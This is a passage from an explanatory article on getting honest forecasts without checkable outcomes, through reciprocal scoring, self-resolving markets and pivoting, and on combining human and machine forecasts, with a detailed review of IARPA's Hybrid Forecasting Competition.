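This is not the only equilibrium. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all repeat the 100 million that a quick search turns up, or all do serious modelling and reach 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If one of them will always do the modelling and the other two know it, only 500 million is an equilibrium. In 2026, people do the quick search by asking a chatbot, and its answer gives them all an obvious number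 to converge on without speaking to each other.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to compete for $100 prizes on accuracy, to compete on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a draw that ignored their forecasts. The table gives the median error on a standardised scale.

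| How people could win $100 | Error of central forecast | Error of full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

The gap between the last two groups on central forecasts could easily be due to chance. The people paid for accuracy did slightly better on the full range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile (p = 0.03). Both groups did clearly better than the group with no incentive to be accurate.

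This result is encouraging, but the study tested only half of the method. The superforecasters on the panel were competing on accuracy, so the participants were predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to be right. On a question whose answer cannot be checked, each group would be predicting the other's forecasts.

A second study, in the summer of 2020, did have that structure. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting US Covid deaths under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. Both favoured a bundle of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would save over 40,000 lives according to the combined forecast.

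Agreement between the teams doesn't show that they were right. Their median forecast for total deaths in 2020, which could be checked, was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. Some later research supported parts of their ranking, including the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But they ranked a stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most of those that US states imposed. When the researchers asked the forecasters afterwards, seven of the 19 who answered admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only about 15%.

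Karger and colleagues themselves raise an objection that is more serious for a company that wants private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it, since the other team probably hasn't seen it. They therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the news the plant manager heard from a delivery driver is much harder to find than an article. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of hearing it, there is a 95% chance that all 50 miss it, and the manager would do best to leave it out of the forecast.

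### Markets that pay out on their own final forecast

A manager with unusual news is more likely to be paid for it if the others can see the forecast and react. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed such a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for improving on the previous forecast, much as under the logarithmic market rule, but the improvement is measured against the final forecast instead of the outcome.

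If the final forecast is *r*, a person who moves the forecast from *m* to *p* earns

*r* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)) nats.

Suppose the market opens at the machine forecast of 60% and the manager moves it to 80%. At $100 per nat, the payment depends on where the market ends up:

| Final forecast | Payment to the manager |
|---|---|
| 60% | −$10.47 |
| 80% | $9.15 |
| 90% | $18.96 |

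The manager expects to earn $9.15, the same as in a market with a real outcome, as long as later traders treat the manager's move as honest evidence and add evidence of their own. Their forecasts may go up or down, but on average the manager should expect the last one to be 80%.

A trader might try to exploit that trust by reporting 95%, to push the final forecast up and be paid for having predicted it. The influence of any one report fades as later traders bring new evidence, so the last few traders get a flat fee, and only those who report well before the end are paid according to the final forecast. The number of traders who must come after them depends on how good the evidence is. If each trader has one sign that is right 80% of the time, at least 21 more traders must follow before the paper's formula guarantees that a false report shifts the expected final forecast by less than one percentage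 point. A company that also wanted an average of 20 traders on performance pay would need about 41 people for each question. That rules out the design for castings orders, but not for a question that a whole industry could answer.

The proof also requires every trader to be rational and indifferent to risk, to start from the same beliefs, and to have evidence that is independent of everyone else's, given the truth. The last condition fails if two managers heard about the night shift from the same driver. It also fails if a manager knows about the shift and a buyer knows about the metal, but the order will be late only when both problems occur.

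Copying the current forecast earns nothing here either. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if everyone makes the same report regardless of what they know, nobody improves on anyone else and the payments are zero. The first trader still earns money, however, if the shared report differs from the opening forecast. If the market opens at 60% and everyone reports 99%, the first trader collects about $46, and no later trader can gain by correcting the forecast.

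A more ordinary risk is that later traders don't believe the manager. If they ask a chatbot, see 60% and move the forecast back, the manager loses $10.47 despite being right. An ordinary market would eventually have paid out based on the late delivery.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, casts doubt on letting an ordinary prediction market pay out at its final price. Such a market is a bubble, since the shares are worth only what the last traders think they are worth. The survey describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The researchers paid the traders at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay, so their accuracy is not evidence that a market can work without those results. Srinivasan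 and colleagues' design at least gives a theoretical reason for honesty, and they say that experiments are the most important next step.

### Choosing a method

Each method replaces the missing outcome with assumptions about the people answering.

| Method | Common beliefs | Questions and people | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a forecast of a peer's answer | Everyone, including the company, agrees on how answers arise | One question, two people (three if they fund each other) | All can gain by giving one agreed answer, unless they fund each other |
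| Bayesian truth serum | People share starting beliefs, which the company needn't know | One question, a large crowd | With α at 1, only part of the crowd can gain |
| Agreement minus chance | The company knows, or can estimate, which answers go together | Two people, at least two or three similar questions | Pays well for copying any shared source |
| The same, within each model answer | As above | Enough questions in each group to compare | Pays nothing for copying the company's model, but may pay for copying another |
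| Reciprocal scoring | People expect others to work hard and reach the same answer | One question, two separate groups | Friends in different groups can agree on a number |
| Self-resolving market | People share starting beliefs and have independent evidence | One question, dozens of people | A trader can gain if a friend makes the final forecast |

Scoring within each model answer fits best for a company that already has a machine forecast, because it is the only one of the six methods that measures what people add to the model's answers across a batch of questions. But it pays only for information that at least two people have. If only one worker recognises a dangerous type of press in the photographs, that worker gets no credit for it and may lose money by disagreeing with a colleague who missed it.

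To reduce this problem, the company can send two buyers to a workshop separately, or give the driver's phone number to a second manager, and then ask each person how likely a late order is. Their agreement is informative because both had access to the same evidence and neither saw the other's answer. This takes a second visit or phone call, so it makes sense only for important questions.

It is often easier to replace the question with one that can be checked. Nobody can settle whether a workshop is "safe", but an insurer's records will show whether anyone was injured there in the next twelve months. The new question leaves out some of what the company cares about, such as near misses, but a worker who notices something that everyone else missed can be paid for being right.

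## Combining human and machine forecasts

Once people have answered, the company has to combine their forecasts and the machine forecast into a single number. Suppose five employees and the model all use the same supplier report, which supports a 20% chance that the castings will be late. The model and four of the employees forecast 20%. The fifth employee, the plant manager, also knows about the night shift and forecasts 80%. The average of the six forecasts is only 30%, because it counts the report six times.

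Asking people to adjust the machine forecast avoids this problem. The manager's adjustment would move the forecast to 80%, and everyone else would answer "nothing to add". But many companies have only full forecasts, or don't yet know how much to trust the adjustments they get.

### Asking people to predict the average

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for their own forecast and their guess at the average of everyone else's. People who have read only the report expect others to agree with them, so the four employees answer 20% to both questions. The manager forecasts 80% but guesses that the others will average 20%, because they haven't heard about the shift. The model has only the report, so the company enters 20% for both of its answers. The forecasts average 30% and the guesses average 20%. If everyone answers sensibly,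 the 10-point gap can only come from private information.

The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this gap to the average once:

30% + (30% − 20%) = 40%.

That is an improvement, but reaching 80% would mean adding the gap five times. For a large crowd, *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) gives the right multiple as 1/(*pw*), where *p* is the share of people who have private information and *w* is the weight that information deserves in their forecasts.

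For example, suppose the public record points to 200 castings next month. Half of a large group of buyers have each heard something different about the supplier. This private information points to 160 on average, which is correct, and should get half the weight in each informed buyer's forecast. The informed buyers therefore forecast 180 on average and the rest forecast 200, so the overall average is 190. Each buyer also guesses the group's average forecast. A typical informed buyer expects the other informed buyers to average 190 and the rest to forecast 200, and so guesses 195. The uninformed buyers guess 200, so the average guess is 197.5. The gap between the average forecast and the average guess is −7.5. The right multiple is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or 4, so the corrected forecast is 190 − 30 = 160.

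The company doesn't know *p* or *w*. The minimal pivot treats both as 1, which gives the smallest possible correction. Rilling proposes adding the gap twice, which gives 175 castings in this example and 50% for the late order. He proves that two is the largest multiple that never does worse in expectation than the plain average, whatever *p* and *w* are. If the right multiple is one, adding the gap twice overshoots by exactly as much as the plain average falls short.

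Rilling tested this on twelve sets of answers from panels of 46 to 165 people. Adding the gap twice beat the plain average on all twelve and had the lowest error of any method on eight. A more elaborate method from *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, which uses the same two answers to weight each person separately, beat it on only two. Adding the gap twice reduced error by 9% when people estimated the calories in photographed food, but by only 1 to 3% on basketball games, the only future events in the collection.

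People's guesses also have biases. In coin-flipping experiments, Palley and Soll found that both forecasts and guesses drifted towards 50%, perhaps because participants expected coins to be fair. The minimal pivot therefore helped most with nearly fair coins and least with heavily biased ones. In a small group, one confused answer can also greatly distort the correction. If one of the four employees guesses that the others will average 50%, the average guess rises to 25% and the correction is halved.

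### Pushing an average towards 0 or 100%

Another common correction makes the average more extreme. Neyman gives an example of two experts who both start at 50%, see some evidence and move to 67%. If they saw the same evidence, the right combined forecast is 67%. If each saw independent evidence that doubled the odds, the combined odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Events that both experts put at 67% will then happen 80% of the time, even if each expert is perfectly calibrated. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes the same range, from 67% when forecasters' information overlaps heavily to 80% when it overlaps little. It recommends plain averaging for people who work closely together and making the average much more extreme for people who have studied separate sources.

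The usual formula raises the odds to a power greater than 1. For example, a power of 2 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that this is a form of Platt scaling, a standard way of correcting forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold. The formula can therefore make up for hedging, which language models also do. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's o3 lowered a forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for an unexpected Wikipedia edit.

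*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, within its model, that moving the average forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it whenever the forecasters disagree. A larger adjustment can easily make the forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) adjusted averages of language-model forecasts by raising the odds to a power of about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. The Brier score got worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The models had probably relied on much the same evidence, so their average would have left out little information for the adjustment to recover.

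For the castings order, pushing the average away from 50% moves it in the wrong direction, from 30% to 19%, further from the manager's 80%. That push makes sense if people would have said 50% without their evidence, but here they would have said 20%. The company should push away from the shared forecast, as pivoting does.

### Learning weights from settled questions

A company with a record of settled questions can measure how much each source deserves to count. Tiwari and colleagues, whose formula for combination value appeared earlier, built a full procedure for this. They had nine sources of outside forecasts, including prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models, and four language models to mix in. For each new question, the procedure uses only earlier questions whose outcomes were already known:

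1. Find the weights, adding up to 1, that would have given the mixture the lowest squared error across all past questions.
2. Do the same separately for each outside source.
3. Move each source's weights towards the overall ones. With *n* settled questions from a source, its own weights count for *n*/(*n* + 50).
4. Mix the forecasts, then use the record of past mixtures to correct any consistent overconfidence or underconfidence.
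5. With fewer than 150 settled questions in total, leave the outside forecast alone.

The third step, shrinkage, keeps a short lucky streak from counting too much. Suppose the best weight on managers' forecasts is 0.3 across all suppliers, but 0.9 at one foundry. The company would use a weight of 0.4 there after ten orders, 0.6 after 50, and 0.78 after 200.

About a fifth of the weights that Tiwari and colleagues fitted were negative. A negative weight can correct for double counting, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the source is bad. Suppose the machine forecast is 20%, the manager says 80%, and a driver with separate evidence says 50%. Both people have already taken into account the order record that the machine used, so adding their log odds counts that record twice. Subtracting the machine's log odds corrects this and gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

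The results on 4,974 questions were as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | |
| Mixture with the same weights for every source | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
| Mixture with separate, shrunken weights | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |
| Most accurate flexible machine-learning method | 0.0730 | 3.57% better |

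The 3.35% gain has a 95% confidence interval of 1.80% to 4.90%, though the smaller follow-up test was inconclusive. The flexible methods had no statistically significant advantage, so a company loses little by choosing weights it can read and check.

The models helped most where few people had contributed to the outside forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

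Tiwari and colleagues also tried showing the models the outside forecast before they answered. The models became more accurate individually (their Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979), but their combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the outside ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A manager who looked only at individual accuracy would miss the drop in combination value and conclude that showing the forecast had helped.

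In this study, adding a language model improved forecasts that came mostly from people. A company that adds people to a strong machine forecast is doing the reverse. The weights are calculated the same way whichever forecast comes from a person, and the advice to collect forecasts independently probably still applies. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes experiments on Estimize, a site that collects forecasts of company earnings, in which the consensus was more accurate when users couldn't see each other's forecasts. Estimize then hid other people's forecasts from all users.

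The 3.35% figure doesn't apply to the company, because it came from versions of gpt-oss and Llama that couldn't search the web and is little evidence about either today's best systems or a plant manager. Models also answer every question, whereas a manager answers a few dozen a year about familiar suppliers and may then change jobs, leaving little data on each manager. The company should therefore start each manager at a weight learned from a group of managers and adjust it slowly as that manager's record grows.

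### Using people only where they help

A single weight on a person's forecasts can hide that they are very useful in some cases and useless in others. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that the available algorithms cannot tell apart. Outcomes vary within such a group, but each algorithm's predictions correlate with them very weakly at most. The researchers then check whether the expert's answers correlate more strongly with the outcomes. If so, they use those answers to predict outcomes within the group. If not, they give the answers no weight.

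They prove that this lowers the squared error in a group by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's answers and the outcomes, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. For orders that the model gives a 20% chance of being late, the plant manager's 80% and 5% forecasts have a covariance of 0.09 with lateness. This guarantees a reduction of 0.032 in squared error, and the actual reduction is 0.09. The guarantee is lower because it assumes that the expert's answers vary as much as possible.

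The main test used 500 chest X-rays and eight leading algorithms for detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth, and three others took the test. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, all eight algorithms said that the patient had the condition. The reported rates imply that 106 of these patients had it and 42 did not, which gives the following figures for that group:

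| Who answered | Correct answers out of 148 | Share with the condition after a "yes" | Share with the condition after a "no" | Brier score using those shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 106 | 72% | (never said "no") | 0.203 |
| Radiologist 1 | 107 | 79% | 49% | 0.187 |
| Radiologist 2 | 97 | 78% | 59% | 0.196 |
| Radiologist 3 | 107 | 74% | 47% | 0.196 |

Replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would gain one correct answer at best and lose nine at worst. The benefit comes from using the radiologist's answer to update the algorithms' probability. A "no" from radiologist 1 lowers the probability from 72% to 49%, which leaves the matter open but could justify another scan. Even radiologist 2, who made more mistakes than the algorithms, improves the forecast.

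These Brier scores are slightly too favorable because they use the same patients to set and test the probabilities. The algorithms also gave only yes-or-no answers here, and their underlying probabilities might have distinguished some patients who received the same answers. Because other radiologists decided what counted as true, some of the gain may reflect habits that radiologists share. However, the three radiologists saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who had examined the patient might have added more.

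Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern when people looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each team had solved an escape-room puzzle. A model was right 72.2% of the time and the most accurate group of people 67.3%, but people's guesses still helped predict the outcome within every group of photographs that the model treated alike.

The method also deals with the shortage of identical cases in the emergency-room study. Alur and colleagues reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. A company could start with cruder groups, sorting orders by machine forecast and supplier size. If managers' answers predict lateness only for orders from small suppliers that the model gives a 10 to 40% chance of being late, the company can stop asking about other orders. But detecting a contribution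 as large as radiologist 1's would take about 100 cases in each group, by the earlier sample-size formula.

### Why different errors matter

The squared error of a plain average of forecasts equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the combined forecast. For a given average individual error, more disagreement therefore makes the combined forecast more accurate. Suppose the model forecasts a 20% chance that an order will be late, the manager forecasts 80%, and the order is late. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Each forecast is 30 points from the combined forecast of 50%, so the average squared distance is 0.09 and the combined forecast's squared error is 0.25. This is lower than the average individual error of 0.34 but much higher than the manager's 0.04.

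Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, applied this to AI forecasters. They work at Mantic, which builds such systems. Using 113 Metaculus questions, they tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best team took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the two made similar forecasts. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so the exact ranking may not hold on other questions.

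Combining forecasts improves accuracy less when their errors are similar. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined 28 Covid models and got a forecast only 1% more accurate than the best of them. Among a set of models that predicted cases, the errors had an average correlation of about 0.60. At that correlation, averaging 28 equally good forecasts leaves 61% of a single forecast's error variance, and adding a thousand more would leave 60%. If a person's forecast had twice a model's error variance but its errors were unrelated to the models', adding it to the 28 with a weight of just under a quarter would reduce the 61% to 47%.

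Variety alone doesn't guarantee that a combined forecast will beat the best individual one. In the venture tournament, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found that even an average of the three best models did worse than the best model alone. This is a reason to learn the weights from data, when there is enough, rather than weight forecasts equally.

### Choosing a method

Each weight that a company estimates from *N* settled questions worsens the Brier score on new questions by roughly *B*/*N*, where *B* is the machine's Brier score. With a *B* of 0.150 and 30 questions, one weight worsens the score by about 0.005. That is trivial next to the plant manager's gain of 0.09, but twice the 0.0025 improvement that the useful person in the earlier example could provide. Tiwari and colleagues had four weights to estimate. At their minimum of 150 questions, the loss by this rule of thumb would be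 about 0.002, which is most of the gain they eventually found.

The following thresholds are a rough guide for a company whose people might add a moderate amount:

| Settled questions with both forecasts | Method |
|---|---|
| None | Ask for adjustments and their sources, and count each source once. If only full forecasts are available from a few dozen people, pivot. |
| About 30 to 150 | Learn one weight for all managers' adjustments, and use it only if the gain is large. |
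| About 150 to 500 | Add separate weights for groups of managers or suppliers, with shrinkage, and recalibrate the result. |
| More than 500 | Look for groups of cases where people help, and stop asking about the others. |

A company that switches to a new model may have to start again at the top of the table, because the old weights no longer apply. It can test the new model on old questions, but only those the model couldn't have learned about in training. Tiwari and colleagues required every question to come at least 31 days after the end of a model's training data. If the company always switches to the newest model, few of its settled questions will be recent enough, so it should keep running the old model alongside the new one until the new one has its own record.

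## The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 2017 to 2020

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tried many of these steps together on hundreds of live questions. The competing teams decided what to show people, which questions to send them and how to combine their answers with machine forecasts. The programme ended before language models could forecast well, so its machine forecasts came mainly from statistical models that extrapolated past figures, such as monthly oil production.

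The Hybrid Forecasting Competition followed a human-only tournament in which IARPA had compared polls with markets. Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers’ Day*, reports that the tournament's winning team, Good Judgment, beat benchmark methods by more than 50%. Goldstein, who managed the new programme, wanted hybrid systems to improve substantially on the tournament's best methods within four years. Teams would face 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as before, which would force them to save people's time for the questions where it helped most. Every system had to involve people, because intelligence agencies would always keep an analyst involved, but simple averages of human and machine forecasts did not qualify.

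IARPA launched the competition in August 2017. It hired teams led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and the University of Southern California (USC), and hired three other organisations to test the teams' systems, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. BBN's contract was worth $14.5 million (Raytheon, 2018).

HRL Laboratories' system, MATRICS, treated people and algorithms as members of one crowd. *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (HRL Laboratories, 2017) describes plans to keep people interested with game elements instead of money, and to learn what the best 2% of forecasters do so that the other 98% could improve. The fullest results come from USC's team. *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020), an article from USC's engineering school, names USC and BBN as the finalists and reports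 that USC's system, SAGE, beat two competing systems in 2019.

### The first trial

The first trial ran from March to September 2018. Too few volunteers stayed active, so in May the organisers added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Beger and Ward (2018), who had built the statistical forecasting module for one of the teams, compared nearly 49,000 forecasts on 156 questions in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. The programme's Brier scores use the same 0-to-2 scale as IARPA's earlier tournament.

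| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers who could see charts of past data | 0.25 |
| Volunteers who could see neither charts nor model forecasts | 0.30 |
| Volunteers who could see charts and model forecasts | 0.37 |
| Statistical model (only questions with suitable data) | 0.39 |
| Paid workers | 0.43 |

Charts seem to have helped the volunteers, and model forecasts seem to have harmed them. But the three groups of volunteers ranked in the same order on the roughly two-thirds of questions that had no chart or model forecast to display, scoring 0.26, 0.31 and 0.38. Beger and Ward consider whether seeing charts on some questions made people better at the rest. A simpler explanation is that the groups differed in ability. On one set of ten questions, the groups had only 20, 8 and 40 active volunteers, so a few good forecasters could account for much of the difference. When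 Beger and Ward allowed for question difficulty and for whether the forecaster was a volunteer, charts helped slightly and model forecasts hurt slightly.

The model did better than every group of people on those ten questions, with a Brier score 55% below the average for all groups. The volunteers who could see its forecasts had Brier scores 24% above that average, so they can't have followed them closely.

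The model was strongest on questions that required counting scattered incidents before any trend was visible. It scored 0.36 on deaths caused by the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, against 0.65 for volunteers, and 0.23 on hacking incidents, against 0.52. Volunteers were far better on food prices, at 0.12 against 0.39, and somewhat better on oil production, probably in part because they could look up figures or news more recent than the model's data. These differences are rough because there were only two to five questions of each kind.

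### How SAGE worked

The second trial, the programme's main experiment, ran from April to November 2019. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. Although volunteers had been more accurate in the first trial, the recruiters now used only Mechanical Turk, choosing people who had taken part in long studies before. They sent 547 people to SAGE and 538 to a control platform with no charts or machine forecasts. Both groups could answer 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi in November 2019. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

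SAGE randomly divided its participants among three displays:

- 190 people saw charts of past data and relevant news articles.
- 158 people also saw a model's forecast.
- 199 people could also switch models, change the period of data the model used, or adjust its forecast.

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. The main model was ARIMA, which predicts the next figure in a series from recent figures and its own recent errors. The team also used exponential smoothing, which averages past figures, giving the newest the most weight. An average of these two methods was the best of 28 candidates and clearly beat a neural network. IARPA's rules prohibited tuning a model by hand for a particular question, and new data sources sometimes appeared only hours before a question opened. Bad data caused most of the poor model forecasts. For example, the OECD and OPEC sometimes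 revise published figures.

A recommender chose which questions each person saw first, based on their record on similar questions and on what they and others had chosen before. It also hid popular questions once people largely agreed on the answers, so that people would answer neglected questions instead.

SAGE's best method then combined the answers as follows:

1. Keep the most recent 40% of people's forecasts on the question, and give the older ones among them less weight.
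2. Give more weight to people with good records, to those who update often in small steps, and to those who write longer explanations with sources and numbers.
3. Early in the season, move the weighted average towards uncertainty. By the end of the season, push it slightly towards 0 or 100%.
4. Add the model's forecast, counting it as eight people of average skill if the question has a data series and as four if it doesn't.

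In the fourth step, the model's weight depends on how many people have answered. On a question with a data series, the model gets half the weight if eight people with average records have answered, and a tenth if 72 have. This is sensible for a system with hundreds of questions and too few people, because the model fills in where nobody has answered. But the weighting ignores what people know about a particular question. If a plant manager with an average record were the only person to answer and gave 80% when the model's forecast was 20%, the combined forecast would be 27%.

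### Where the improvement came from

SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the 0.3398 of the best method using only the control group. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports the same improvement for the programme. Each side could enter 40 official methods, and picking the best one afterwards makes both scores look slightly better than they should. The gain was modest for a programme that aimed to substantially outperform the previous best methods. IARPA ended the programme in May 2020, after nearly three years instead of the planned four.

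SAGE also had twice as many people to draw on, because its best method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own participants'. Benjamin and colleagues later recalculated the forecasts with parts of the system removed, which allows the gain to be split into three steps:

| Forecasts combined | Brier score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, best control method | 0.340 | |
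| Control group, SAGE's method | about 0.330 | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE's participants, SAGE's method | about 0.308 | 66% |
| The same people plus model forecasts | 0.307 | 3% |

The first improvement came mostly from SAGE's method pushing the average less towards 0 or 100% than the control method did, especially early in the season. Applying SAGE's method to the enlarged pool of people, without any model forecasts, accounts for 97% of the gain.

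The 3% figure understates the models' share of the benefit. About two-thirds of SAGE's participants could see model forecasts before they answered, and in the table, anything they learned from those forecasts counts as a human contribution. On questions where their strongest model was available, Benjamin and colleagues found that the combined forecast of people who could see model forecasts had a 6% better Brier score than that of people who couldn't. Adding model forecasts at the last stage improved the score by 2 to 3%.

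The 6% and the 2 to 3% are reductions in the Brier score, while the 97% and 3% are shares of SAGE's lead over the control group. That lead was 0.0333, so 3% of it is 0.001, or about 0.3% of the Brier score. This is still less than expected, since an improvement of 2 to 3% on the 45% of questions with suitable data should come to about 1% over all questions. The enlarged crowd probably left the models less to correct, and the weaker models that SAGE used on other questions probably added little or did harm. None of the effects at individual stages was statistically significant, so chance may also explain some of the mismatch.

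The middle step in the table, about 0.022, is hard to interpret because SAGE's participants differed from the control group in several ways. They had charts, model forecasts, training and recommended questions, and they also made the crowd larger. Crowd size was probably not the main cause, because randomly discarding 38% of the forecasts in a simulation raised the Brier score only from 0.397 to 0.402.

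### Who gained from the models

The average participant who saw model forecasts did slightly worse than the average participant in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. They base this on the best quarter of scores in each group, after adjusting for question difficulty. On questions with charts, the cut-off for the best quarter was −0.618 with model forecasts and −0.545 in the control group (lower is better).

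That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because across all questions, scores were also the most spread out in the group that saw model forecasts (a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.96 in the control group). A wider spread makes the best quarter look better even if nobody has become more skilful. The conclusion is still plausible. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, quotes Andres Abeliuk of the SAGE team as saying that the better forecasters could tell when to trust the model and when to trust their own research. Most people used the models less than the team had expected, and those who could adjust the models rarely did.

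Matching people to questions helped at least as much as showing them a forecast. By the end of the trial, people who received recommended questions had Brier scores up to 7% lower than people who saw a standard list. In the same simulation, the team dropped the least accurate forecasters each time a batch of questions closed and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. The Brier score fell from 0.397 to 0.375, although the system used only 38% of the forecasts. People who took a half-hour training course later did 0.56 standard deviations better than those who had only read popular articles about forecasting.

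On 153 questions that both people and models had answered, the best model was more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best combination of forecasts from people who hadn't seen model forecasts. The model and this combination did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. Choosing the better forecast for each question could have improved accuracy a great deal, but the team found no simple feature of the questions that predicted which would be better. Near the end of the trial, they trained a filter to recognise model forecasts that would beat the human combination. Given one that would and one that wouldn't, the filter could pick the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

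### Whether it drew out private information

The competition was a poor test of whether people can supply what a model lacks, because nobody earned anything for doing so. Participants received $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts. Someone who took part every week would have earned about $700 for participating over the season and at most $400 in accuracy prizes. The prizes rewarded accuracy rather than improvement on the models' forecasts, so people could compete for them by copying the models, the best of which beat the average person. Benjamin and colleagues write that the recruiters prioritized keeping participants over rewarding accuracy, and that the rules limited what teams could add.

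The participants were also unlikely to know anything unusual about the questions. A taxi driver in Nairobi might notice filling stations running short well before the official gasoline price goes up, but few Mechanical Turk workers could. The recommender was the closest thing to a search for special knowledge, and the gain from it is encouraging. But it relied on people's forecasting records and choices, so it could not detect personal connections, such as a cousin who drove a fuel truck.

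People had information that the models didn't use, but much of it was in the news. An ARIMA model forecasts oil production from past figures, so it can't use a news report that a pipeline has exploded. Anyone who had seen the report had information that was private relative to the model. Today's AI forecasters also read the news, so the value that people added in 2019 is a poor guide to what they could add now.

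The trial's records are public and could support a better test against the old models. The control group and SAGE's charts-only group answered without seeing any model forecasts, so a researcher could calculate how much their answers would improve an ARIMA forecast. The same test wouldn't work for a current language model, which may have learned the outcomes in training.

IARPA did pay for improvement on an existing forecast in a separate contest, open to outsiders. Entrants received a stream of individual human forecasts and a forecast that combined them. They could submit forecasts from any method, with or without other data. The first round, in 2018, had 165 questions, and Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, beat 16 other teams. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2* reports that most entrants reweighted the human forecasts, only two used outside data or models, and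 none significantly beat the combined forecast. IARPA concluded that further work on weighting and recalibrating the same human forecasts was very unlikely to produce much more improvement.

The second round, in 2019, had 304 questions and $250,000 in prize money, including up to $120,000 in bonuses based on how far the top five entrants beat the combined human forecast. The winner received $69,923, of which $33,000 was the first prize. The remaining $36,923 matches the bonus for beating the combined forecast by at least 20%. By the same arithmetic, the second- and third-place entrants beat it by 15 to 20%, and the fifth-place entrant by 5 to 10%.

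That looks better than SAGE's 10%, but SAGE had to beat the best of many control methods, while these entrants had to beat only one. They were also the top finishers in a large field, where luck affects the rankings. The bonus may have encouraged entrants to look for information that the combined forecast lacked, or it may have attracted better statisticians.

### Hybrid forecasting since the programme

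*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the competition's data to test a simpler way of combining people and machines. One person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. On 52 questions from the competition, this method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% fewer human answers. But the machine alone was more accurate still, both on these questions and on 422 ForecastBench questions, where the machine was a language model.

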